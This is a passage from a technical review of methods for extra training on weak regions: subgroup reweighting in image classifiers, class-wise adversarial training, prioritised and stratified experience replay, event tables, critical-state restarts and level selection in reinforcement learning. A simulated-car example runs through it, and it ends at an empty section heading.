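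GEORGE's clusters contained most of the weak groups but also many other images. On CelebA, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 88 per cent of them, but they made up only 14 per cent of the cluster, so most of the extra weight went to other faces. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained network, blond men made up 93 per cent of the matching cluster. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent, even though the cluster now contained only 68 per cent of the blond men. The pretrained features worked less well on the other datasets, so no single set of features was best for all of them.

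Mixed clusters also hide failures. After GEORGE's retraining on CelebA, accuracy was 70.8 per cent in the worst cluster but 53.7 per cent in the worst true group. An engineer who saw only the clusters would underestimate the classifier's worst error rate by about 17 percentage points.

Clustering sometimes found groups that nobody had labelled. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, nearly half the benign images contained a coloured patch that made them easy to recognise. In 70 per cent of runs, GEORGE also divided the benign images without patches into those that had needed a biopsy to diagnose and those that had not. Retraining barely changed the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking) for the biopsy cases, which went from 0.875 to 0.876, while the overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. Group DRO with the true labels did no better on the biopsy cases.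 They may be hard to classify from a photograph, since doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose them.

Garg and colleagues' method relies on the network learning the shortcut first. Suppose 95 per cent of images fit the shortcut and the network follows it 98 per cent of the time. The network then misclassifies 98 per cent of the rare images and 2 per cent of the common ones, so about 72 per cent of its errors are rare images. On the real datasets, the hard branches contained 82 per cent of landbirds on water and 73 per cent of blond men, but only 47 per cent of the benign lesions without patches. If the rare images are also easy to learn, they can no longer be identified from the network's errors.

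Automatic discovery can also fail altogether. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) left out some datasets because the discovery method SpRAy did not produce usable group labels. In other datasets, each rare group had only two validation examples, which made the choice of model unreliable.

### Weak groups that are not the cause

A group can have a high error rate without being the right group to reweight. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers arranged the training images so that a pacemaker was a misleading clue to the diagnosis, matching it in 95 per cent of images of one sex and 80 per cent of images of the other.

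On validation images with the same bias, accuracy differed by about 12 points between the sexes but only 6 between patients with and without pacemakers. Reweighting by sex, the natural choice for an engineer looking for weak regions, would leave the classifier relying on the pacemaker, because the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in at least 80 per cent of the training data however the two sexes are weighted. Training can weaken this link if the groups combine the diagnosis with the pacemaker.

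Alloula and colleagues tested reweighting and two methods that change the network's design. Grouping by the attribute with the visible gap, which was sex in the X-rays, left the classifier worse than ordinary training did in 10 of 16 experiments. For the reweighting methods, accuracy in the worse of the two groups defined by that attribute averaged 70.5 per cent after ordinary training, 69.4 after reweighting by the attribute, and 77.9 after reweighting by the diagnosis and the misleading clue. Random groups usually made the classifier worse too, but splitting useful groups more finely did little harm. Reweighting still worked when a fair number of the group labels were wrong. The improvement therefore depended mostly on whether the groups captured the cause of the errors.

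The simulated car's crashes might cluster at night because the roads are icier then. If so, extra night driving with the same proportion of ice may not teach the car to handle ice.

Removing one cause can also expose another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this with a linear classifier that adds a feature's strength when it points to the right label and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. The answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose a bird's shape has strength 2, its background 3 and a watermark 1.5, and the shape is always correct. With a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is right. If training removes the watermark's influence, the total drops to −1 and the classifier gets these images wrong. When both shortcuts are misleading, the same change raises the total from −2.5 to −1, so the answer is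 still wrong. Removing the watermark's influence therefore breaks one group and repairs none. Removing the background's influence first would have made the answers right in every group.

In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. In simulations, 98.4 per cent of the losses that the theory predicted occurred. Alavi removes shortcuts by editing the training images, for example by replacing their backgrounds, rather than by reweighting. When only half the images were edited, 35 per cent of the predicted losses occurred, so partial changes to the training data may cause less damage.

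Even the right groups can contain smaller weak regions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of images inside the rare group of CelebA. One competing method had done slightly better than the paper's own on the standard benchmark, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7 per cent after the change.

### Adversarial training by class

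In image classification, adversarial training usually means training on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to make the classifier fail. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured its effect on each class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten equally common classes. After ordinary training, the classifier failed on every altered image. After adversarial training, it failed on 82.7 per cent of altered cat images but only 34.3 per cent of altered car images. Errors on unaltered images also rose, from 11.3 to 34.8 per cent for cats and from 1.8 to 6.1 per cent for cars.

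Xu and colleagues tried two ways to help the weakest classes. One gave more weight to classes with high error rates. The other allowed larger pixel changes to images in those classes during training, which forces the classifier to keep those images further from the boundary where its answer changes. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images, average | Unaltered images, worst class | Attacked images, average | Attacked images, worst class |
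|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| More weight on the worst class | 19.2 | 28.3 | 58.2 | 80.1 |
| Adjusted weights and larger pixel changes | 17.0 | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

Simply adding weight to the worst class helped it slightly but raised both average errors, because other classes got worse. Combining adjusted weights with larger pixel changes lowered the average and worst-class error on attacked images, but raised the average error on unaltered images by 1.5 points. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the same combination improved all four measures. The worst class's error under attack fell from 73.7 to 64.0 per cent, and the average from 46.4 to 43.9.

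Another experiment shows why extra weight alone did so little. Xu and colleagues split the errors on attacked images into those the classifier made even without an attack and those it made only under attack. When they gave the attack-only errors on deer up to 4.5 times the usual weight, those errors became rarer, but the classifier got more unaltered deer wrong, so one type of error replaced the other. Allowing larger pixel changes for deer reduced the attack-only errors without this side effect.

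All these tests attacked the finished classifier, but they used the same kind of attack as in training, so they don't show how the classes would fare against a different kind.

Later work still aims to protect the weakest class but uses different methods. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes one later method that adjusts the training settings for each class and improves worst-class performance while maintaining the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) derives the class weights from distributionally robust optimisation and proposes a score that combines average and worst-class accuracy, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other.

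*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to oversampling. It applies extra regularisation to hard examples instead of extra weight, so the model fits them less closely. Robustness improved in both the five easiest and the five hardest classes of CIFAR-10.

### Why the results may not carry over to agents

A classifier's answers don't affect which images it sees next. Waterbirds on land therefore keep the same share of the natural mix, and researchers can calculate the new average accuracy from the new group accuracies. An agent's actions, however, can change how often it enters each group of states. Suppose wet junctions make up 1 per cent of the situations a car meets, and it fails at 40 per cent of those junctions. Failures at wet junctions then make up 0.4 per cent of all situations. If retraining halves the failure rate there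 but the car's new routes take it through wet junctions three times as often, that figure rises to 0.6 per cent.

Fixing the starting conditions doesn't remove this difference, because the states within each episode still depend on what the agent does.

Each training image for a classifier also comes with the right answer, so the classifier can learn from every extra image of a waterbird on land. An agent that learns from rewards may learn nothing useful from extra practice in a region where it always fails, as with Kakade and Langford's agent, which almost never reached its goal.

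## Experiments that reweight stored experience

The simplest way to give an agent extra practice is to change how often it trains on each transition in its replay buffer. A transition records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. Uniform replay gives every stored transition the same chance of entering a training batch. Researchers have changed those chances according to how badly the agent predicted each transition, or by dividing the buffer into strata. They have mostly measured learning speed and average return, which can improve without any gain in worst-case robustness.

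### Prioritised replay

Many agents with a replay buffer estimate Q(s, a), the return they can expect after taking action a in state s. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares that estimate with what the agent finds one step later:

δ = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a car's estimated return from braking at a junction is 10. It brakes and receives a reward of 1, and its highest estimated return from the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −4.5, so braking turned out worse than estimated.

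Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replayed surprising transitions more often. They gave transition i a priority pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every chance above zero, and drew it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α ÷ Σₖ pₖ^α.

The exponent α sets the strength of the preference, and α = 0 gives uniform replay. To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiplied each update by an importance weight:

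wᵢ = (1 ÷ (N × P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. They typically used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. With these settings, the agent replays a transition about 16 times as often as one with a hundredth of its error. After the correction, the transition has about 5 times as much total influence at the start of training and no extra influence at the end. (In practice they also rescaled the weights within each batch, so these figures are approximate.) The method is therefore designed to learn faster, rather than to give difficult states a permanently larger share of the training objective.

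Schaul and colleagues found that prioritised replay sped up learning on Atari video games. When they added it to DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, its score rose substantially in 41 of 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the median rose from 48 to 106. With a stronger version of DQN, the median over 57 games rose from 111 to 128, and the agent with prioritised replay matched the best median of the agent with uniform replay after 38 per cent of the training time.

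A small experiment on handwritten digits came closer to oversampling a weak group. Schaul and colleagues removed 99 per cent of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 but tested on all ten digits equally. Prioritised sampling without the correction performed nearly as well as training that gave the rare digits 100 times the usual weight, even though the method was not given the list of rare digits.

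An agent's TD error in a state does not measure how often it fails there. If a driving agent always crashes at a certain junction and correctly predicts the crash, its TD error there is zero, and prioritised replay will rarely return to that junction. A junction that the agent crosses safely but faster than it predicted can have a much larger error.

### Why it helps early and what limits it

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, showed that sampling examples in proportion to their error is equivalent to sampling uniformly with a different loss. Suppose a network's prediction for an example is wrong by e, and the loss is e²/2. The example's update to the network's parameters is then proportional to e. If training also selects the example with probability proportional to |e|, its average update is proportional to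 |e| × e, as it would be under uniform sampling with a cubic loss, |e|³/3.

A cubic loss gives large errors more influence than a squared loss does. Higher powers would increase that influence further, and in the limit only the largest error would matter. Error-based sampling is therefore a small step from an average objective towards a worst-case one, but the worst case here is a badly predicted transition, which is not necessarily a crash.

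The equivalence also explains the fast start. In the simplest case, an error e shrinks at a rate proportional to e under the squared loss and to e² under the cubic loss, so the cubic loss reduces it faster until e falls below 1, and more slowly after that. In Pan and colleagues' example, 1,000 training examples all start with an error of 2, and the cubic loss gives smaller errors than the squared loss until both have fallen to about 0.57.

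This advantage depends on up-to-date priorities, but prioritised replay recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so all the other priorities come from earlier versions of the network. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of these outdated priorities by fitting a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side and slowly on the other. Refreshing every priority after each update worked much better than refreshing only the sampled ones. It also helped on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

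The other limitation Pan and colleagues identified is poor coverage. The buffer may contain only a small part of the state space, so the largest stored errors may not be the largest errors the agent would make. When they cut the curve-fitting data to 400 examples, the advantage of prioritized over uniform sampling shrank considerably, even with fully refreshed priorities.

### The 50-state chain

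Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, chose a task that should favour prioritised replay. An agent starts at the left end of a row of 50 states and moves left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right end and 0 otherwise. Information about the reward has to travel back along the row one state at a time, so replaying well-chosen transitions should save a lot of training.

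The experiments compared uniform replay with three prioritised methods: Schaul and colleagues' full algorithm; a "naive" version that sampled in direct proportion to the TD error, without importance weights; and a version that used a learned estimate of the average TD error in each state, which is less sensitive to chance.

In the first experiment, the agent moved at random and only had to predict its return from each state. When it used a table with a separate estimate for each state, all three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a small neural network, the advantage was smaller, and the naive version's predictions got worse at first and then improved.

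Panahi and colleagues suggest that the network generalised too much from the transitions it replayed most often. The naive method concentrates on the final step, where the reward is. Because the network's parameters are shared across states, raising the estimate for the last state also raises the estimates for nearby states, and can raise them too far, whereas a table would leave the other 49 unchanged. The agent then uses those inflated estimates as targets for the states before them. This creates new TD errors, which lead to more replay and spread the mistake along the row.

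They tested this explanation by calculating the targets from an older copy of the network, which slows the feedback. The longer they waited before updating the copy, the smaller the early rise in error. But the delay also slowed the useful spread of information from the reward, so the method did only slightly better than uniform replay. This is a clear case of extra training in one place damaging the agent's estimates elsewhere, although prediction error spread rather than failure.

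The advantage disappeared when the agent had to choose its own moves. When the agent used a table, uniform replay beat two of the prioritised methods and tied with Schaul and colleagues' version. When it used a neural network, 50 runs of each method were not enough to show a clear difference. Preventing the same transition from appearing twice in a batch helped with tables but made little difference with networks. Panahi and colleagues then ran 100 trials on each of four other control tasks, and no prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay on any of them.

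One of those tasks was Mountain Car, and one of the methods recalculated all its priorities every ten steps. Pan and colleagues had found that fresh priorities helped on the same task, but they used a smaller network, in which each update disturbs more of the other estimates. Stale priorities may therefore matter more for small networks.

### When a large error is only luck

Some outcomes surprise an agent because they are random, and more practice cannot make them predictable. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues that the TD error does not separate this noise from what the agent can still learn. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, show how the noise can distort what an agent learns.

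In the simplest test, a safe action always pays 2, while a risky one pays 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. If the agent already has the correct estimate and the buffer holds one win and 99 losses, the win has an error of 99 and each loss an error of 1. With α = 0.6, prioritised replay draws the win about 14 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Even after partial correction with β = 0.4, the win has about 5 per cent of the influence, so the risky action appears to pay about 5, more than the safe one. In the experiment, the prioritised agent eventually learned to choose the safe action, but its success rate averaged over training was 61 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for uniform replay.

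Their remedy uses the priorities to pick a group of transitions with the same state and action, then draws evenly from within that group, so the priorities don't affect which outcome is chosen. For video games, where exact states rarely repeat, they grouped screens using a network that compresses each screen into a short code. They tested this on five simplified Atari games. During training, they lowered 2 per cent of the positive rewards by 30 points and raised the others slightly to keep the average the same. The table shows the average return over the course of training, measured in the unmodified games.

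| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | Prioritised groups, even sampling inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Prioritised replay did very badly in four of the games, and the remedy recovered most of the lost performance. But the remedy did not clearly beat uniform replay in any game. It did worse in Freeway, and the differences in the other four games could have been due to chance. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof chose the learning rates on the unmodified games, so further tuning might have helped ordinary prioritised replay. In two of their three simpler environments, full importance correction closed most of the gap.

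An engineer who oversamples wet junctions could introduce the same distortion. If the car crashes at 40 per cent of them and the engineer replays only the crashes, the car may learn that every approach to a wet junction ends in a crash. It might then stop on the open road to avoid reaching one. The engineer can prevent this by replaying crashes and safe crossings in the proportions in which they occurred.

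### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent results for prioritised replay are mixed. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), it was a baseline for a method that uses a vision-language model to pick transitions. Prioritised replay raised the success rate after a million steps from 20 to 76 per cent on a maze task with a locked door, and from 44 to 62 per cent on a second task. The vision-language method reached 100 and 88 per cent, so TD error was far from the best guide to useful experience. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found that prioritised replay took fewer episodes to learn to balance a pole on a cart, but its final performance was no better and it ran for about two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

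The largest recent comparison is *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026). On 29 tasks with simulated humanoid robots, prioritised replay performed about as well as uniform replay. It gave a modest gain when one network learned 20 tasks together, but took considerably more computing time. The choice of sampling method mattered most when the agent collected data quickly and trained on each transition only a few times. A mild preference for recent transitions worked better than prioritising by error.

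The researchers also found that concentrated sampling can itself be harmful. They compared three methods that favoured recent experience equally on average but differed in how evenly they spread their samples. Compared with uniform replay from a large buffer, the most evenly spread method improved average performance over training by 12.9 per cent, sampling uniformly from a smaller, more recent buffer improved it by 4.6 per cent, and the most concentrated method lowered it by 41.4 per cent. This suggests that an engineer who oversamples a weak region should still draw from the whole buffer.

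Because draws are random, some transitions come up more often than their priority warrants and others never appear. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, temporarily blocked transitions that the agent had already drawn more often than expected. This raised average scores in 8 of 10 Atari games, mostly by small amounts.

### Dividing the buffer into strata

*Stratified Experience Replay* (Daley, Hickert and Amato, 2021) argues that uniform replay is already biased, because it trains most on whatever the agent does most often. Suppose a buffer holds 990 records of a car driving straight on at one point on an open road and ten of it braking at one wet junction. Uniform replay draws the junction 1 per cent of the time. The paper's method first picks a distinct state-action pair at random, then one of that pair's recorded outcomes, so the junction and the open road each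 get half the training. Outcomes within each pair keep their natural proportions, as in Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's remedy.

The agent learned much faster on two small grid tasks. The gains were modest on 11 Atari games, where most state-action pairs occur only once and so each form their own stratum. Repetition was still common in some games, such as Atlantis, where nearly 20 per cent of the stored samples were redundant after a million steps.

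Clustering can extend the idea to states that are similar but not identical. *State Distribution-aware Sampling for Deep Q-learning* (2018) gives each game screen a short binary code and treats screens with the same code as one cluster. *Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws an equal quota from every cluster and uses TD errors only to choose within it, so a few transitions with large TD errors cannot crowd out an entire region. *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (2021) assigns priorities to the clusters themselves. Its importance correction uses the probability of drawing the cluster multiplied by the probability of drawing the transition from it.

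Equal quotas correct for how often the agent visits a region, but not for how often it fails there. Two equally rare regions get the same amount of extra training, even if the car always succeeds in one and always crashes in the other. An engineer could instead set the quotas by failure rate, which would oversample the weak regions in the buffer.

### Event Tables

In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) let engineers choose the strata by specifying events, such as passing through a gap or overtaking another car, and a history length for each. The agent saves every transition in a default table. When an event occurs, the agent also copies the steps leading up to it into that event's table. Each training batch takes a fixed share from every table.

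The history matters because an event's value has to reach the decisions that led to it. Replaying only the moment of overtaking would teach the agent little about how to approach the car in front. When each history begins near where another ends, they form a path from the start of the task to the goal, and the agent gets extra training along that path.

Kompella and colleagues prove a speed-up for agents that store their estimates in a table of states. Let η be the total share of training drawn from the event tables. For states whose best routes to the goal are in those tables with at least a given probability, the theorem says that, with at least that same probability,

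samples needed with event tables ≤ (1 − η)²ᵐ × samples needed without them.

Here m is a whole number, and larger values require shorter histories. With η = 0.3 and m = 1, the agent needs at most 49 per cent as many samples. The proof compares theoretical bounds on the number of samples, so it doesn't predict the exact reduction in an experiment. The proof also requires events in states that the best policy visits more often than the current one does, or at the end of the best policy's route. Kompella and colleagues acknowledge that choosing perfect events would require already knowing where the best policy goes.

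These events mark states that matter for good behaviour, which are not necessarily weak regions. For example, a gap between two rooms may be essential to reaching the goal even if the agent never fails there. However, Kompella and colleagues suggest that events with negative rewards can also be useful for keeping a neural network from forgetting rare dangers.

Event tables can introduce the same bias as replaying only the crashes. Suppose a risky manoeuvre is equally likely to end in a pass or a crash, but only passes count as events. The passes then appear in two tables and the crashes in one, so the agent overrates the manoeuvre. Kompella and colleagues derive weights that correct this bias, but warn that the correction can slow learning in continuous environments. In their tests, where the environments were mildly random, they used longer histories instead.

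In a small grid world, badly chosen events usually did little harm as long as at least 70 per cent of each batch came from the default table. With a smaller share, agents with badly chosen events did worse than agents using uniform replay. The default table plays a similar role to the natural episodes in the mixing bound.

Two of Kompella and colleagues' grid experiments measured more than average return. In one, each episode required the agent to avoid lava, find a gap or open the correct door. Under uniform replay, the agent learned the two easier skills but failed at the door. With event tables it learned all three, which improved the worst known stratum with no loss of the other skills. They also tried an optimiser that limits conflicts between the skills' gradients. It sped up early learning but lowered the final return.

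In the other experiment, the agent always began training in the same corner of an obstacle course, and the researchers regularly tested it from a point three squares away, near some spikes. Agents with uniform or prioritised replay learned to finish from there but lost the ability as training continued. Tests from the usual start would not have revealed this loss. Agents with event tables, including one for touching spikes, kept improving.

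### Racing in Gran Turismo

Kompella and colleagues then trained agents in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game. The first task was a "slingshot" pass, in which a car gains speed in the slipstream of the car ahead to overtake it. They created one table for driving in a strong slipstream and another for winning, and gave each 10 per cent of the buffer and of every batch.

Five agents were trained with event tables and five with uniform replay. The uniform-replay agents began winning after between 70 and 505 epochs, while all five event-table agents were winning consistently by epoch 110. In the races they won during the last 100 epochs, the event-table agents had an average margin of 18.4 metres, compared with 14.4 for the uniform-replay agents. The gains were smaller when the slipstream event was too common or too rare. These results concern learning speed and average margin, so they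 don't show how an agent handles its most difficult opponents.

The second task is much closer to training on a weak region. A car drove alone and lost time for leaving the track. As it improved, it left the track so rarely that the uniform buffer held few examples, and it repeatedly drifted back to cutting corners. Kompella and colleagues added a table that kept the last seven seconds of each episode in which the car left the track and then stayed back on it for two seconds. The table made up only 1 per cent of each batch and of a 10-million-step buffer, which is room for roughly 1,400 incidents.

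They tested the current policy on three laps after every fifth epoch. The table covers epochs 1,000 to 2,000.

| Measure | Event table | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that left the track, average of all runs | 11.1% | 25.3% |
| Policies that left the track, best run | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Policies that left the track, worst run | 18.0% | 30.5% |
| Average best lap, policies that stayed on the track | 114.61 s | 114.46 s |

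With the event table, the share of policies that left the track fell by more than half, and even the worst run did better than the best run without it, though laps took about 0.15 seconds longer. Part of the benefit may come from keeping incidents longer rather than from giving them extra weight, because new driving steadily pushes old incidents out of the main buffer, while only another incident can push one out of the event table. The table excludes any incident from which the car never recovers, and those may be the most serious ones. All the tests used the same car and track as the training.

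Sony's earlier Gran Turismo agent, which beat champion human drivers, divided its buffer by training scenario, with separate tables for situations such as driving alone and driving in traffic. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) kept scenario tables for a newer racing agent that can change its driving style on request. For an agent that plays the combat game Horizon Forbidden West, they used event tables, one for each fighting style. They report that stratified sampling was important in Gran Turismo but the event tables made a negligible difference in Horizon. One possible reason is that the Horizon agent already recalculated the rewards of each stored transition under four other randomly chosen styles, which gave it practice in every style without separate tables.

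### What averages and buffers leave out

Panahi and colleagues' results show that an average can hide unreliable agents. One of their four control tasks was Cliffworld, where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The average learning curve for uniform replay had only a small dip, but when they plotted all 100 runs separately, they found agents that had learned the task and still periodically performed very badly, even late in training. The methods that used an estimate of the average TD error learned no faster, but they had fewer of these collapses, which was their one clear benefit.

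The Atari and humanoid comparisons measure average performance, usually over many games or tasks. A higher median score doesn't show where the remaining failures are, so it is compatible with any of the three outcomes in the four-region table. The door test and off-track counts give better evidence, but only for failures the researchers had already identified. The researchers didn't train an adaptive adversary against the finished agent in any of these experiments.

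Replay only reweights experience the agent has already collected, and the buffer may lack the right actions even for a familiar state. If a car has braked late at every wet junction, it can replay many crashes but has no record of what happens when it brakes early. The engineer can collect that experience by running new episodes, either from different starting states or on training levels selected by a score similar to a replay priority.

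Pan and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a model of the environment. Their method searches for states where the agent's TD error would be large, including states the agent has never visited, and uses the model to generate imaginary transitions from them. But if the model has learned from the same limited driving as the agent, it will probably be least accurate in those states.

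## Experiments that change start states and training environments

New episodes can supply the actions that a replay buffer lacks. An engineer can direct these episodes towards weak regions by cutting easy ones short, starting the agent in chosen states, or selecting the levels it trains on. Several experiments with these methods also measured worst-case performance, which the replay studies seldom did.

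### Cutting easy episodes short

Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *CoachNet*, left the starting conditions alone and abandoned episodes that looked easy. A separate network takes the first five states of an episode and estimates the probability f that the agent will fail. The episode then continues with probability

min(f^α + μ, 1).

The exponent α corrects for predictions that are too high or too low, and μ gives every episode some chance of continuing. Episodes that don't continue end after their first few steps, and a new one begins. The method gradually raises μ to 1, so training returns to the natural distribution.

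On a simulated hopping robot, the average prediction was 0.88 for episodes that ended in failure and 0.19 for those that did not. If the robot fails in 5 per cent of episodes, α is 1, μ is 0.1 and every prediction equals the average for its group, failures make up about 15 per cent of the episodes that continue. But if the network predicts 0 for some type of failure, those episodes continue only one time in ten, and their share of training drops to less than a third of its natural level. Until μ rises, the agent gets less practice on any weakness the predictor misses than it would without the method.

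On three simulated walking and running robots, agents trained this way earned more reward on average and failed less often than agents given the same number of ordinary training steps. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues counted failures of all kinds together, so a large fall in one kind could hide a smaller rise in another.

### Restarting from critical states

RICE starts a share p of its training episodes from critical states and the rest in the usual way. It finds the critical states by training a "mask" network that controls, at every step, whether a random action replaces the agent's own. The mask network receives the agent's reward plus a small bonus for each replacement, so it learns to replace actions wherever a random one does little harm, and the states where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. For the car, a random choice of speed might not matter on an empty road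 but could cause a crash at the entrance to a junction.

RICE bases its exploration bonus on how unfamiliar a state is. It measures this by training one network to predict the output of a second network, whose random parameters stay fixed. The prediction error is large for states unlike those already visited.

Cheng and colleagues applied RICE to eight tasks where an agent's training had stalled. The table gives the average reward on three of them (higher is better).

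| Further training | Driving | Network defence | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | −23.64 | 14.36 |
| Ordinary starts | 13.37 | −23.58 | 14.93 |
| Critical states only | 7.62 | −26.98 | 14.53 |
| RICE with randomly chosen states | 11.72 | −25.94 | 15.09 |
| RICE | 17.03 | −20.02 | 16.56 |

Restarting only from critical states made the driving agent worse than it was before the extra training. The standard deviations of the driving scores were about 2 points, so this drop is less certain than RICE's gain, but the network-defence agent also got worse. Restarting only from critical states did worse than continued training from ordinary starts in five of the eight tasks, and RICE did best in all eight. Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to the agent overfitting to too narrow a set of starting states.

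The choice of states also mattered. When RICE used states chosen at random from the agent's trajectories, the driving agent did worse than with ordinary starts, even though it still had the mixture and the exploration bonus.

RICE differs from the critical-states-only method in both the mixture and the exploration bonus, so the table cannot separate their effects. In a further experiment that varied p, values of 0.25 and 0.5 worked best, while 0 and 1 did poorly. Removing the bonus also noticeably lowered performance. For the car, this suggests starting only a quarter to a half of its episodes near wet junctions. All these scores are average rewards, so they don't show whether the driving agent's remaining failures were in the same places as before.

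### Replaying and editing levels

Choosing a level changes the environment as well as the start state. A training program can generate thousands of mazes or terrains, but most teach the agent little because they are too easy or impossible. Methods for picking the useful ones belong to a field called unsupervised environment design.

Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) applies prioritised experience replay to whole levels. It generates random levels, scores each one by running the agent on it, and keeps the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. PLR then draws training levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used recently, because old scores may be out of date. A "robust" version trains the agent only on replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring.

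ACCEL extends this loop with small random edits to levels. It takes a high-scoring level, changes a few features, scores the result and keeps it if the score is high enough. In the car's simulator, an edit might add a junction to a town or increase the rain slightly. Over many rounds, the levels can become more complicated as the agent improves.

PLR and ACCEL usually aim for levels with high regret, but the best achievable return is unknown in most environments, so both methods use a substitute. One common score, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, R_max, and subtracts the return V that the agent predicts from each observation oₜ, averaged over the episode's T steps:

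(1 ÷ T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

Another, positive value loss, measures how far outcomes exceed the agent's predictions and counts any step where they fall short as zero.

Both scores depend on the agent's predictions, which can be poor. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. On one level it always succeeds, but it cannot see the goal from a distance and predicts an average return of 0.6. On another it has never succeeded and predicts 0.1. Maximum Monte Carlo gives the mastered level a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the unsolved one 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If both levels are solvable, their true regrets are 0 and 1, so the score ranks them in the wrong order.

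### What the scores select in practice

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers built a simulator in which a wheeled robot with a laser range-finder must reach a goal without hitting walls. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a PLR-trained agent never solved to those it always solved, and computed both scores for each. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the agent's success rate but not with learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly.

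They then examined the levels that each method had stored during training.

| Levels | Average success rate | Median success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
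| Chosen for learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The buffers meant to hold high-regret levels were full of levels the agents could already solve. The agents' average success rates were higher on these levels than on random ones, although part of that difference probably comes from impossible levels, which random generation produces and the scores tend to leave out. An engineer who used these scores to find weak regions would mostly oversample regions where the agent is already strong.

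Rutherford and colleagues proposed Sampling for Learnability, which measures success directly. It scores a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of succeeding and 1 − p is its room for improvement. Both matter because the agent needs some success to learn from reward, and the score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. For the single robot, they tested the agent on 5,000 new random levels after every 50 training updates and trained it on the 100 with the highest scores.

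In the original four-region example, wet junctions have a learnability of 0.21, and the other regions have about 0.02 each. But a level the agent fails 90 per cent of the time gets the same score as one it fails 10 per cent of the time, and a level it always fails gets zero. If the car always crashes when the mirrored lorry appears, this method would not select that situation until training on other situations had taught the car to survive it at least occasionally.

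The single robot trained only on levels from the selected set, with no random levels mixed in. RICE did poorly at the comparable setting of p = 1, but it finds its critical states along the existing agent's own trajectories, whereas learnability sampling keeps drawing from the full range of levels. Learnability sampling can also correct some of the forgetting it causes. If the agent starts to forget a level type it had mastered, its success rate there drops below 100 per cent and those levels become eligible again. This correction fails if the agent forgets them completely between two rounds of testing.

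### Results on the worst levels

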